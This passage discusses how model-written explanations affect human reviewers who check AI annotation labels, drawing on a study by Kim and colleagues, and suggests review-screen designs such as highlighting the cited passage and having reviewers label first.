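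Explanations would keep reviewers from changing about 100 correct labels, so they could improve overall accuracy when most labels are correct. But they would make reviewers slightly worse at finding the model's errors, which is usually why a project has reviewers. The actual numbers would differ, because reviewers can read the text and don't have to rely on general knowledge.

In annotation, the text being labelled corresponds to the source. When participants had links, they opened at least one in only 22% to 28% of cases, so reviewers may not look for a passage unless it is in front of them. The review screen should therefore show the cited passage highlighted in the full text. Reviewers could also choose their own label before seeing the model's label and explanation. Kim and colleagues did not test that order, but it would at least prevent a persuasive explanation from influencing the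 reviewer's first judgement.
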